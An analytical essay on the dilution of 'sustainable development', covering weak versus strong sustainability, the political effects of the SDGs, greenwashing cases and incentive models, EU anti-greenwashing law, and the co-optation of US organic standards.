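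Scoones also describes the fate of an offshoot, "sustainable livelihoods", a phrase coined by a committee working for Brundtland's commission. Policymakers paid it little attention until it appeared in a British government paper on overseas aid in 1997. Soon a large part of the aid department had adopted the name and had a substantial budget. Officials and consultants turned a checklist that Scoones had written for researchers into a "framework", and then into a suite of "approaches". Within a few years the network fell apart, for what he calls parochial, bureaucratic reasons. He believes that the same thing often happens, and perhaps always does, when a buzzword becomes part of administrative routine. Officials produce action plans and indicators, and the political argument that made the word urgent fades.

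### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists have given "sustainable" meanings precise enough to test. They treat whatever supports future wellbeing as a stock of capital, which can be made (*M*, such as factories and roads), human (*H*, such as skills and health) or natural (*N*, such as forests and fisheries). If Δ stands for the change in a stock's value over some period, the two main definitions are:

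- Weak sustainability: Δ*M* + Δ*H* + Δ*N* ≥ 0
- Strong sustainability: Δ*N* ≥ 0

Weak sustainability requires that total capital not fall. Strong sustainability requires that natural capital not fall, whatever happens to other capital. A country that clears a forest worth 100 and builds factories worth 120 meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

| | Change in value |
|---|---|
| Natural capital | −100 |
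| Made capital | +120 |
| Human capital | 0 |
| **Total** | **+20** |

The country is weakly sustainable, because its total capital has risen by 20, but it is not strongly sustainable, because its natural capital has fallen by 100. The two definitions differ on whether factories can replace a forest. Supporters of the weak definition assume that they can, at least at the margin, and it's hard to see how a poor country could develop without converting some of its natural wealth into schools and roads. Supporters of the strong definition reply that nobody can manufacture an extinct species or a replacement climate, and that poor people often depend most directly on the natural assets that disappear. Even the deforestation of the United States from colonial times onwards might count as sustainable under the weak definition, because it helped to build up so much other capital.

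The weak definition does rule some things out. If the country invests only 40 of the forest's value and spends the other 60 on imported luxuries, its total capital falls by 60 and it fails the test. The result also depends heavily on prices. Suppose the forest had been preventing floods, a service worth another 30 that nobody counted. The true loss is then 130, so the original scheme with the factories reduces total capital by 10 and fails the weak test too.

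Strong sustainability would still allow a country to clear the forest if it restored wetlands that economists value at 100, because its total natural capital would not have fallen. Some economists therefore apply the rule separately to "critical" natural capital, which nothing else can replace. Strong sustainability also doesn't guarantee weak sustainability. If a country preserves every tree but its roads and bridges lose 20 in value, its total capital falls even though its natural capital is intact.

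Brundtland's definition was easy to adopt because it doesn't specify what future generations need to inherit, which makes it compatible with either rule. A government that has committed itself only to "sustainable development" can choose whichever test it passes. If it had instead committed itself to weak sustainability and published its accounts, the rule would have been lenient, but others could have checked whether the government broke it.

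### Whether the vagueness is a fault

In an early and influential critique from 1991, which both Paton and Purvis et al. draw on, Sharachchandra Lélé distinguished two meanings of sustainable development. One was sustained growth, which he considered a contradiction. The other was ecologically sound development with social aims, which he thought worth having if its supporters would say clearly what it involved. He wanted them to stop concentrating on growth and admit the inadequacies of mainstream economics. He also found the official reasoning simplistic: poverty damages the environment, growth reduces poverty, and freer markets produce growth, so free trade protects nature. Each step may hold in some places, but the conclusion requires all of them to hold together and growth to do less damage than poverty.

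Other scholars reply that Lélé was asking for something political ideas can't provide. They call sustainable development "essentially contested", a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s for concepts whose proper use people dispute with no prospect of settling it. Democracy, freedom and justice are standard examples, since nearly everyone accepts the words but argues over what they require in practice. Michael Jacobs, who applied this idea to sustainable development, held that people broadly agree on Brundtland's definition and that the disputes around it are real political arguments about the direction of society, which an official definition would hide rather than settle.

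This seems right about why the arguments never end, but a contested concept can still rule things out if there are clear cases that all sides reject, and sustainable development lacks these. People disagree about whether democracy requires proportional representation, but few would accept a hereditary dictatorship as a version of it. Who is contesting the concept also matters. Paton, who thinks there is no "authentic" sustainable development to recover, argues that its ambiguity left it open to whichever ideology was strongest, which from the 1980s was a belief in free markets.

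In 2015, two legal scholars denied that sustainable development was a vague concept. They argued that critics had lost sight of its history and were attacking a loose popular usage. They described it as a way of making decisions, with the central requirement that whoever decides about development must consider the environment at the same time. Supporting principles say that polluters should pay, that the public should take part, and that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection. The scholars said that no reasonable observer could call it sustainable to clear a rainforest and impoverish the people living there.

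They conceded that the framework has no overall environmental goal, but saw this as a strength because circumstances differ so much. They also expected practice to make the term more precise, as it had with "wetland". That word appeared in 1907 as a polite substitute for "swamp", and decades later it was the basis of a detailed American programme of legal protection.

Their defence succeeds against the claim that sustainable development can mean anything at all, but it is less convincing on how much the concept excludes. They distinguish decisions that consider the environment from decisions that must meet an environmental goal, and prefer the second kind. But American law already requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and an agency that has done so may still go ahead with a damaging one, so a requirement to consider the environment can leave the outcome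 unchanged. The wetlands example also depended on legislators and regulators deciding to write binding rules, which time alone doesn't bring about.

A more modest defence is that even a vague norm constrains what officials can say. A minister whose government has endorsed sustainable development can't easily announce that future generations don't matter. He has to defend a new coal mine in terms his opponents also use, and they can quote his own commitments back at him. If this works, symbolic adoption should gradually lead to changes in policy, as officials find it awkward to keep acting against their stated commitments.

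### Evidence from the Sustainable Development Goals

The Goals are a good test of that defence because nearly every government endorsed them and none is legally bound by them. In 2022 a team of 61 scholars published an assessment of more than 3,000 studies of the Goals' political effects. Its concluding chapter, *The Sustainable Development Goals as a transformative force*, explains that evidence of governments changing course would have supported the claim that global goals can steer policy without legal force or large funding.

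The team looked for changes in how people talked, in laws and policies, and in institutions. According to *Research frontiers on the governance of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2024), they found that the Goals had so far mostly affected how people understood and discussed sustainable development. Some governments had created new bodies or rules, but this varied widely between countries. There was little evidence that governments had reallocated money. Many chose the Goals that matched their existing plans. Paraguay's development plan for 2030 dated from 2014, a year before the Goals existed, and the government never merged the two. Four years after adopting the Goals, South Africa approved an energy plan in which coal would still supply 59 per cent of its electricity in 2030.

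The assessment partly supports the modest defence. In several countries campaigners used the Goals to hold their governments to account, and cities were often more ambitious than national governments. But in other places political elites used the language of the Goals to make arrangements that excluded people seem legitimate. One study found that Paraguay's government worked on the Goals mostly with agribusiness companies and gave civil society groups no meaningful role.

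The scholars relied mainly on journal articles in English, so they probably missed effects in some countries. Many of the studies also assumed that the Goals had caused any change after 2015 that was in line with them. That assumption should exaggerate the Goals' influence, but the scholars still found little of it outside speeches and documents, which makes their conclusion more persuasive.

More recent figures show a similar gap between governments' stated support for the Goals and their budgets. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a research network under UN auspices that supports the Goals, surveyed its experts on 64 countries and the European Union for *Government Efforts to Implement the SDGs* (2026). In 83 per cent of cases, the government had a unit to coordinate work on the Goals, but only 45 per cent mentioned the Goals in the national budget and 15 per cent had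 budget lines for them.

Even official talk of the Goals may be declining. The survey found that the head of state had referred to them in an official speech in 38.5 per cent of cases in 2025, down from 64 per cent in 2023. SDSN suggests that this reflects a worsening international climate, changed priorities and perhaps "gradual dilution". The drop may partly reflect a different mix of countries in the two surveys, but it is a bad sign for anyone who expects official language to influence policy. Local governments, by contrast, published 105 voluntary reviews of their progress in 2025, up from 62 the year before. *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?* (Hickmann, Senit and Sun, 2026) likewise describes the Goals as being in serious crisis while also taking root in some institutions.

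Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals is a separate question from their political influence. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) covers 139 targets with enough data to show a trend. Of these, 15 per cent are on track or already met, 21 per cent show moderate progress and 32 per cent marginal progress. Another 17 per cent have stagnated, and 15 per cent are worse than in 2015. Some gains are large. For example, electricity now reaches 92 per cent of the world's population. But the figures can't measure how much of this progress would have happened without the Goals.

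Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals shows which parts of the idea have fared worst. SDSN's *Despite Geopolitical Headwinds and Slow Progress* (2026) lists the Goals for life in the oceans and on land among those furthest off track. Finland, Sweden and Denmark lead the overall ranking, yet all three face significant challenges on consumption, climate, oceans and land, partly because of what their people consume and the damage this does abroad. Writers in 1972 had most wanted to restrain consumption in rich countries.

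The Sustainable Development Goals have at least made it easier to show when a country is failing, although nobody can compel it to meet its targets. Nearly 40 per cent of the indicators had no internationally agreed method of measurement when governments adopted the Goals, but all of them do now. Anyone can look up which targets a country is missing.

A few governments have stopped endorsing the idea. The United States formally opposes the Goals, and in 2025 it and Argentina were the only countries that consistently voted against UN resolutions linked to sustainable development. This is opposition rather than dilution, and it suggests the phrase still means something a government might want to reject. More than 170 countries voted for every resolution that mentioned sustainable development. Those votes required little of them, and SDSN projects that the world will achieve only 16 per cent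 of the targets by 2030.

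## How firms claim an idea without acting on it: greenwashing

Governments gain some goodwill by endorsing sustainable development. Firms can gain money, because some customers will pay more for a product that seems better for the environment. A firm that makes a false or misleading environmental claim collects the extra money without paying for the improvement.

American firms began to make environmental claims in large numbers in the late 1980s. The share of new products carrying such claims rose from 0.5 per cent in 1985 to more than 9 per cent in 1990, according to EBSCO's *Lawsuits Against Mobil Draw Attention to Green Marketing*.

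The word "greenwashing" dates from the 1980s. NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?* gives the usual account, that the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined it in a 1986 essay after visiting a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. *Awash in Greenwash* (King, Regan and Roche, 2023) adds that the hotel was then pouring concrete for new bungalows, metres from the reefs it said it wanted to protect. But Westerveld probably wasn't the first to use the word, because Grammarphobia (2022), a language blog, traces it to an August 1983 editorial in *The Louisville Times*.

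The hotel's notice may well have been true, since washing fewer towels does save water. It was misleading because it mentioned a small benefit, which also saved the hotel money, but left out the much larger damage next door. The speaker in the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first example of "greenwash", from a British anti-nuclear magazine in 1987, is more forgiving, saying "thank god for it, because they create some very good nature reserves", while complaining that the same people were commissioning nuclear power stations.

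### The Hefty bags

The oil company Mobil, which made Hefty rubbish bags, spent about five years arguing that degradable plastic would not solve America's waste problem. In 1988 it held symposia around the country promoting using less plastic, recycling more, and burning or burying some of the rest. At one, its head of solid-waste management said that degradable plastics were no solution but that marketing them had public relations value. The maker of Glad bags, a competitor, was already selling a degradable bag, and within about a year Mobil was too.

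Mobil's "degradable" rubbish bags contained an additive that made them decompose faster in sunlight. Most rubbish bags end up in landfills, which operators seal against light, air and water. *How Sincere Are the New 'Green' Marketers?* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) quotes the director of a plastics and packaging council as saying that modern landfills "are built to absolutely minimize any degradation". The label was therefore false for nearly every bag that customers threw away, though it was true of a bag left in the sun. SourceWatch's *Mobil Chemical's 'Biodegradable' Plastic Bags* cites a 1993 Greenpeace guide in which a Mobil spokesman admits that degradability is "just a marketing tool", though the guide was not a neutral source.

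In March 1990 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, began an investigation. That month Mobil announced that it would stop calling its Hefty bags degradable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hefty to Drop Degradable Claim* (1990). Seven states sued anyway in June. Texas settled within weeks, and the other six settled a year later for $25,000 each, without Mobil admitting that it had misled anyone, the newspaper reported in *Mobil Settles Hefty Issue* (1991). In 1993 the FTC ordered Mobil not to call its plastic bags degradable, or to claim any environmental benefit for bags that would go to a landfill.

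The case helped make other firms' claims more precise. The FTC issued national guidelines in 1992, and by the middle of the decade, EBSCO reports, packages once labeled "Recyclable" carried advice to check whether the buyer's area had a recycling facility. Regulators had less success with claims that were accurate but irrelevant. Some paper cups carried the words "Contains no CFCs", although nobody makes paper cups with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

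The Hefty brand later passed to Reynolds, which sold transparent Hefty "recycling" bags that recycling plants couldn't recycle. In a settlement announced by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2024), Reynolds and the retailer Walmart gave up $216,670, including all their profits from the bags. Arizona also sued, alleging that the bags could jam sorting machinery and send the recyclables inside them to landfill. If so, some people who bought the bags to recycle ended up recycling less. Reynolds settled in 2026 for $212,000 and agreed to print "These Bags Are Not Recyclable" on its packaging nationwide, according to *Attorney General Mayes Announces Settlement with Hefty® Parent Company Reynolds*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

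### When a false claim pays

Suppose an environmental claim earns a firm a premium *m* on a batch of goods. If the claim is false, the firm has a probability *p* of being caught and suffering a penalty *F*, which includes fines and lost customers. If the claim is true, the firm has paid *C* for the improvement behind it.

- A false claim earns *m* − *pF*, so it pays when *m* > *pF*.
- A real improvement earns *m* − *C*, so it pays when *m* > *C*.

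A firm with no scruples will choose whichever option earns more, so it will improve only if *C* is less than both *m* and *pF*. The table shows what happens when the premium is 100, the penalty is 500 and the improvement costs 60.

| | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **False claim** | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 125 = −25 |
| **Real improvement** | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 60 = 40 |

With a 10% chance of getting caught, lying is the firm's better choice, even though the penalty is five times the premium. Raising the chance to 25% removes the gain from lying, but the firm would do better by improving as soon as the chance passes 12%.

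The model also shows why taking back a firm's profits, as Minnesota did, is a weak deterrent. If the penalty *F* equals the gain *m*, a false claim still earns *m*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive unless the authorities catch every offender. At *p* = 0.1, they would need to take ten times the gain to remove that profit.

American penalties in the 1990s were probably much lower than that. An FTC official later counted 25 agreements with companies since the agency issued its guidelines. In each case the company agreed to stop the advertising and accepted an order against future deception, so a first offence cost a firm little more than new packaging, apart from any bad publicity.

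Money isn't the only influence on these decisions, since many managers would rather not lie. Some improvements also save more than they cost, as the hotel's towels did. Firms with such managers, or with such improvements to make, will behave better than the model predicts.

### What false claims do to honest firms

Greenwashing also takes money from firms whose claims are true. If buyers can't tell true claims from false ones, the premium they will pay falls in proportion to the share of claims that are true. If half the claims are true, a premium of 100 falls to 50, and an honest firm whose improvement costs 60 would lose 10 by continuing, so it stops improving.

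When a firm whose claim is true leaves, the problem gets worse, because a smaller share of the remaining claims are true. For example, ten firms might all call their products "green". Five are lying and never face a penalty. The other five have made real improvements, at costs of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70.

| True claims | False claims | Premium | Honest firms that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Those with costs of 60 and 70 |
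| 3 | 5 | 37.5 | The one with a cost of 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 28.6 | The one with a cost of 30 |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7 | The one with a cost of 20 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | None left |

Five products are still labelled "green", but the label no longer distinguishes them from other products. The honest firms gave up because buyers had stopped paying for the difference, not because the firms had weakened their own standards. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the same kind of collapse in a used-car market where only the sellers know which cars are bad.

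The collapse doesn't have to go this far. If the honest firms' costs were 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, all of them would survive at a premium of 50. Honest firms can also pay an outside body to check and certify their claims, though this works only if buyers trust the certifier.

The damage also depends on what buyers believe. If they trust every label, the premium stays at 100 and honest firms do fine alongside the liars. But honest firms fail, even when most claims are true, if buyers have read so much about greenwashing that they distrust every label. Campaigners who expose a particular liar therefore help its honest rivals, but they could hurt those rivals by teaching the public that all green claims are lies.

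Environmental groups complain that greenwashing hurts honest producers. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German campaign group, announced a court victory in November 2026 in *Greenwashing bei Unilever gestoppt*. Its director said that loose claims about sustainable farming put organic producers at a disadvantage because their food costs more to grow. EBSCO's *Greenwashing* likewise says that false claims have made consumers mistrustful, which has harmed the whole market. Neither source measures the harm, so its size remains uncertain.

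### How common greenwashing is

The greenwashing figure that campaigners and officials quote most often comes from a 2020 study for the European Commission. Researchers assessed 150 environmental claims about a wide range of products in the EU, judged 53 per cent vague, misleading or unfounded, and found no supporting evidence for 40 per cent.

This is a small sample for such an influential number. Even if the researchers had drawn the 150 claims at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. People also overstate the finding. The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, for example, states that three in four products on the EU market carry a green claim and that over half of those claims are vague, misleading or unfounded, as if every claim had been checked. And a vague claim isn't necessarily false. A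 firm that writes "kinder to nature" on a bottle may or may not have improved the contents, so the study can't supply a value for *q*.

Later in 2020, the Commission and national consumer authorities searched websites for green claims and picked out 344 that looked dubious. They had reason to think that 42 per cent of these were exaggerated, false or deceptive. In 59 per cent of cases, the trader hadn't provided easily accessible evidence. Because the authorities selected claims that looked dubious, the rates among all green claims are presumably lower.

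Estimates of how common greenwashing is depend heavily on how it is defined. TerraChoice, a Canadian marketing firm, examined 5,296 products in 2010 and found at least one of seven "sins of greenwashing" in over 95 per cent of them. One of the sins was advertising a single green feature while ignoring other environmental harms, which almost any short message on a package does.

Pledges are harder to assess because most of their deadlines haven't arrived. In 2022 the NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, examined the climate pledges of 25 very large companies. Most had promised "net zero" or something similar, which should mean cutting emissions almost to nothing and removing the remainder from the air. The institute calculated that their actual commitments would cut emissions by only about 40 per cent on average. The companies were not a random sample, but the comparison is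 useful because it shows how far their plans fall short of what they promised.

### Why firms do it

In *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (2011), Magali Delmas and Vanessa Burbano define a greenwashing firm as one that has a poor environmental record and communicates positively about its environmental performance. By this definition, a firm can stop greenwashing by improving its conduct or by keeping quiet about it.

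Delmas and Burbano group the causes of greenwashing into pressures from outside the firm, features of the organisation, and the psychology of individual managers. Outside the firm, customers, investors and competitors all reward a green image. Weak and uncertain regulation, which Delmas and Burbano consider especially important, means that firms risk little by projecting a false one. Mobil fits this account well. Its competitor already had a degradable bag on the shelves, and according to EBSCO, the FTC had done little about environmental claims and had cut back its rule-making during years of deregulation.

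The people who write a firm's advertisements may not know what its engineers have achieved, and managers' bonuses may depend on meeting a marketing target. The firm can then mislead its customers without anyone deciding to lie. Individual managers also tend to consider a claim in isolation, to care more about this year's sales than next year's lawsuit, and to be too optimistic. In the incentive model, managers respond to the probability of exposure they imagine. If *p* is really 0.25 but they think it is 0.1, they will make the claim and lose money.

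### Why exposure can make firms say less

*Greenwash*, a 2011 paper by the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, showed that raising *p* to deter greenwashing can backfire. In their model, a greenwashing firm reveals its environmental successes and hides its failures. An activist group may investigate, and it punishes any firm it catches greenwashing. It doesn't punish firms that say nothing, since they may not know how they are performing.

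Suppose a well-regarded firm has cut its water pollution but increased its air pollution. Customers would pay a premium of 50 if they knew both facts, and 80 if they heard only about the water. If the firm said nothing, they would assume from its reputation that it was doing fairly well and pay 60. When the expected penalty for half-truths is 10, the firm advertises the water improvement and earns 70. If activists raise the expected penalty to 40, the half-truth would earn only 40, so the firm stays silent and earns 60. The activists have stopped the greenwashing, but customers still don't know about the air pollution, and now they don't learn about the water improvement either.

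By contrast, if a firm had a bad reputation and customers would pay it only 30 when it said nothing, it would do best under the higher penalty to reveal both facts and earn 50. Scrutiny therefore makes some firms more honest, but those with good reputations are the most likely to fall silent. Lyon and Maxwell suggest encouraging firms to adopt internal systems for tracking their environmental effects. A firm with such a system can't plausibly plead ignorance, so customers will treat its silence as bad news.

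This kind of silence is now called "greenhushing". South Pole, a company that sells carbon credits, surveyed more than 1,200 firms in 2022 and reported that nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets didn't plan to publicise them. The survey recorded only intentions, and South Pole had a commercial interest in the subject. The finding is consistent with Lyon and Maxwell's result, but it can't show that firms planned to stay quiet because they feared exposure.

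When firms stay silent about their environmental efforts, fewer of them misuse the movement's terms, which helps protect what those terms mean. But silence also removes examples that competitors might have felt obliged to match.

### The European rules

The EU's rules on green claims became much stricter when Directive 2024/825, usually called EmpCo, took effect on 27 September 2026. Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, reports that it bans generic claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly", even in existing brand names. Companies may no longer call a product carbon neutral on the basis of offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. They may not boast of something the law already requires of every competitor. If they promise a future improvement, they need a detailed plan that an independent body has verified. Sustainability labels must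 be based on recognised certification schemes.

Companies that break the rules could face fines of 4 per cent of their revenue from the product in the country concerned, which may be too little on its own. In a 1990 American poll, 78 per cent of consumers said they would pay 5 per cent more for environmentally safe products. If a false claim lets a firm charge €105 for something worth €100, a 4 per cent fine on every sale would take only €4.20 of the extra €5. The other sanctions Clancy mentions look more serious, since a firm might have to withdraw the product from shops or run advertisements admitting to greenwashing.

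The EU had intended to pair this directive with a Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023. King and colleagues note that it would have required "independent verifiers" to check the evidence for environmental claims. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, after the largest group in the European Parliament had asked it to, and negotiators cancelled their final round of talks. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, concluded that only half of the EU's two-part system had survived. Companies can't make unfounded claims, but they have no clear way to prove their claims are well founded.

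The surviving half should still restore some meaning to environmental terms. A firm that used to write "eco-friendly" now has to say what it has done. That is hard to fit on a small package, and Clancy describes shortening a fully supported claim as one of the challenges of complying. When people retell a claim, they drop its conditions most readily, and the law requires firms to keep them.

The new rules took effect too recently to judge how strictly governments will enforce them. The most prominent recent rulings relied on older law. In June 2026 a Paris court ruled against Danone's water brand Volvic for labelling its bottles "carbon neutral" and "100% recyclable". Residuos Profesional's *Condena por greenwashing en Francia a un fabricante de botellas de agua* (2026) calls this the first judgment on those terms for mass-market products.

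In November a Hamburg court ruled against Unilever, which had sold potato dumpling dough as "from sustainable cultivation". According to Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the judges considered "sustainable" so vague that a firm using it must state its criteria and explain how it ensures that farmers meet them. Unilever had given its growers only non-binding guidelines, and the court held that unenforced principles are worthless from the start. The UN has set no such requirement for governments, which can call their policies sustainable without defining the word.

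Courts elsewhere have been less receptive to greenwashing suits. A New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of New York City's suit accusing BP, Exxon and Shell of deceiving consumers about their petrol and their investments in alternative energy, according to Law360's *Energy Companies' Win In NYC Greenwashing Suit Affirmed*.

Campaign groups brought several of the successful European cases. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Umweltlügen von Wirtschaftsverband gestoppt* reports that after a court barred a fuel industry association from advertising oil heating as "future-proof", the group began proceedings against ten more companies and municipal utilities. Where the law lets campaigners sue, the movement partly controls *p*. A movement that can't afford lawyers, or whose terms the law doesn't cover, has to rely on publicity.

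### Whether insincere promises become useful

Some scholars think critics are too hostile to empty talk. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013) that a company can stimulate improvement by announcing ideals it hasn't reached. Employees may take the announcement seriously, and outsiders can quote it back at the company. Supporters of sustainable development make the same defence when they say that a vague norm constrains ministers.

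The French oil company Total provides the best recent evidence for this view. In May 2021 it renamed itself TotalEnergies and launched a large advertising campaign about its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050. Three campaign groups sued in March 2022, and in October 2025 a Paris court ruled that the company had misled consumers. Notre Affaire à Tous' *Le droit de la consommation à l’épreuve du greenwashing climatique* (2026) calls this the first time a court anywhere had penalised a major oil company for deceiving consumers about its climate commitments. The group was one of the claimants, so it has reason to stress the case's importance, but it is right that the case depended on the company's own publicity, which gave the claimants a promise to compare with its conduct.

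However, the court made the company answer for its advertising and did not order it to become carbon neutral. The other cases ended similarly. Mobil stopped calling its bags degradable but didn't have to make bags that would decompose in a landfill, and Reynolds can keep selling its bags in Arizona as long as the package states that they aren't recyclable. Consumer law protects buyers from deception, so a firm can usually comply by dropping the word. This reverses some of the dilution, because the word is no longer applied to products it doesn't describe. But the firm's practice stays much the same unless it needs the word enough to change what it does.

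There is less evidence that firms are held to their claims outside the courts. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu traced 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. About 60 per cent met their targets, 9 per cent missed them, and 31 per cent stopped mentioning them. Announcing targets had earned companies better press coverage and higher environmental ratings, but those that missed them suffered no measurable loss in share price, coverage or ratings. The media reported on only three of the 88 failures.

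The 60 per cent success rate is higher than a cynic would expect, but it doesn't show that the targets caused the cuts. Companies may have chosen targets they were going to meet anyway, and the pandemic reduced many firms' emissions in 2020. The finding about the failures does more damage to the argument that even insincere promises are useful to critics. Critics can use an old promise only if somebody remembers it and checks, and almost nobody did so for these companies.

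A firm can also withdraw its promise before the deadline. Big American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group whose members had pledged to align their lending with net zero by 2050, and the alliance shut down in October 2025. The EU's new requirement for a verified plan should make the remaining pledges easier to enforce, since a court can check a firm's conduct against a dated plan more easily than against an ambition. But the requirement also gives firms that don't intend to act a good reason not to make a pledge.

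## How standards change when large firms join: organic food and fair trade

Certification, in which an outside body checks products against a written standard, protects shoppers from false claims but not from changes to the standard. A firm that prints a false claim on its packaging risks a lawsuit, but it avoids that risk if the definition behind the claim changes to fit the product it already sells.

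In *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards*, Jaffee and Howard (2010) compared organic and fair trade, the two labels they considered the most significant attempts to reform the food system through the market. Both followed roughly the same sequence. A movement wrote a demanding standard, and growing sales then attracted large firms. These firms gained influence over the body that wrote the rules, and the rules moved towards what the firms were already doing.

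Economists call it regulatory capture when a rule-making body comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. If a change to a food standard saved ten manufacturers $1 million each and cost five million shoppers $3 each in lower quality, the shoppers would lose $15 million and the manufacturers would gain only $10 million. But each manufacturer would have good reason to send a lawyer to every meeting, while few shoppers would spend an afternoon fighting over $3.

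### Organic food and the federal rule

In the 1970s and 1980s, American organic growers ran their own certification groups, and some states passed organic laws. Their definitions differed, so a carrot could qualify as organic in one state but not in another. Growers and certifiers wanted a national standard, partly to stop fraud, and Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990. The act required the Department of Agriculture to write the rules with advice from a National Organic Standards Board, whose 15 members include farmers, food processors, environmentalists and consumer advocates.

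The US Department of Agriculture's first draft of the national organic standards, in December 1997, would have allowed organic producers to irradiate food, spread sewage sludge on fields and plant genetically engineered crops. It drew 275,603 public comments, nearly all of them hostile, and the department withdrew it. The final rule, which took full effect in October 2002, banned all three practices.

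This episode doesn't fit the theory of capture well. Thousands of people with little money at stake wrote in, and they won. The draft also didn't come from large organic firms, since the organic trade opposed it too. But the public was reacting to sewage and radiation, which are easy to explain and unpleasant to think about. The list of additives permitted in organic biscuits has never caused as much anger, and the industry had more success on that issue.

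In January 2005 a federal appeals court agreed with Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower from Maine, that the 1990 Act didn't allow synthetic ingredients in processed food labelled "organic". Manufacturers were already selling many such products under the department's rule. Many of the ingredients were harmless, such as synthetic vitamin C, and banning them would have removed a lot of organic food from the shops. That autumn, at the urging of the Organic Trade Association, whose members included large food companies, Congress amended the Act to allow synthetic ingredients.

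In 2013, the department made a less visible change to how the board reviews synthetic substances on the approved list, which it does every five years for each substance. Previously, a substance came off the list unless two-thirds of the voting members wanted to keep it, but now it stays on unless two-thirds vote to remove it. With all 15 members voting, six could once end an exemption and can now preserve one. In the same decade, an employee of Driscoll's, a giant berry company, held one of the board's seats for farmers.

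### A rule that forbids stricter rules

The 2002 rule also stopped certifiers from requiring practices beyond the federal standard as a condition of using their seals, except in states that win approval for tougher requirements. A certifier that thinks hens need twice as much outdoor space as the rule requires must still certify any egg farm that meets the rule, and shoppers can't tell from its seal which farms exceed it.

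Before 2002, the movement's own organisations certified organic food, so a group of growers who disliked a weak standard could keep a strong one and try to persuade shoppers that it was worth paying for. Afterwards, they had to persuade the federal government to strengthen its standard or use a word other than "organic" for their own.

There is a good argument for the restriction. Few shoppers will study several definitions of "organic", and a law that prevents stricter versions from using the word can also keep out weaker ones. When environmental groups began certifying timber, parts of the timber industry set up competing schemes. Food companies could not do the same with "organic". But whoever influences a single legal definition influences every product that carries the word.

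Some farmers have found a way around the restriction. The Real Organic Project, which dissatisfied growers started in 2018, certifies only farms that already hold the federal certificate and adds its own requirements under a separate label. The growers objected partly to hydroponics, which means growing plants in water and nutrients without soil. Many pioneers of organic farming thought its whole point was to care for the soil, but the department lets hydroponic growers use the federal label, and in 2017 its advisory board voted 8 to 7 against a ban.

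### What "organic" still rules out

The before-and-after test gives a mixed result. The baseline here is what many American growers meant by the word in the early 1970s.

| | Early 1970s | Federal rule since 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Genetically engineered crops | Not yet an issue | Ruled out |
| Processed food with synthetic additives | Ruled out | Allowed, from an approved list |
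| Very large farms | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Sale far from the farm | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Poor pay for farmworkers | Against the ideals of many, but no written rule | Allowed, if otherwise legal |

Organic standards kept the restrictions on inputs and added a ban on genetic engineering. These restrictions suited regulators and agribusiness as well as the movement, because an inspector can check inputs from a farm's purchase records and a large company can comply by replacing some products with others. Limits on scale would have excluded large companies.

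The organic standard never covered labour. In 2004 California restricted hand-weeding, because years of stooping injure workers' backs, but exempted organic farms, which can't use most herbicides. The wider ecological aims survived in part. The standard requires farmers to rotate crops and look after their soil, but it gives them much more latitude on these practices than on pesticides, and hydroponic growers have used that latitude.

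Some rules have become stricter since. Several large egg producers had been counting roofed porches as outdoor access for hens. The department issued a rule against this in January 2017, withdrew it in 2018 under a new administration, and issued a similar one in 2023. The new rule gave most producers until January 2025 to comply, but existing egg farms have until 2029 to provide the outdoor space. So capture, if that is the right word, is incomplete and reversible, although reversing it has been slow.

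### Did organic farming become conventional?

In 1997 Daniel Buck, Christina Getz and Julie Guthman drew on their study of vegetable growing in northern California to argue that organic farming there was coming to resemble the agriculture it was meant to replace. Agribusiness was moving into the most profitable crops and the most profitable stages of the trade. Guthman later described how this affects farmers who still hold the original ideals. When organic lettuce earns more, land that can grow it becomes more expensive. A tenant who wants to rest a field, or rotate in a lower-value crop to restore the soil, may no longer be able to pay the rent, and may have to farm more intensively despite her beliefs.

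Researchers elsewhere found weaker versions of this. Henning Best analysed a 2004 survey of 973 organic farmers in three German regions and saw early signs of a shift towards conventional farming. Newer farms were more specialised and slightly larger than older ones, and a growing share of farmers didn't hold pro-environmental views, though the great majority, including most newcomers, still did.

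California's expensive land and enormous produce industry make it an unusual place to generalise from. Its rules also differ from Germany's. European law sets a minimum for organic food but lets private associations such as Bioland and Demeter certify farms to stricter standards under their own names, so German farmers who want to meet stricter standards have established labels to sell under. This may partly explain why German organic farming changed less, but the two places differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show that it does.

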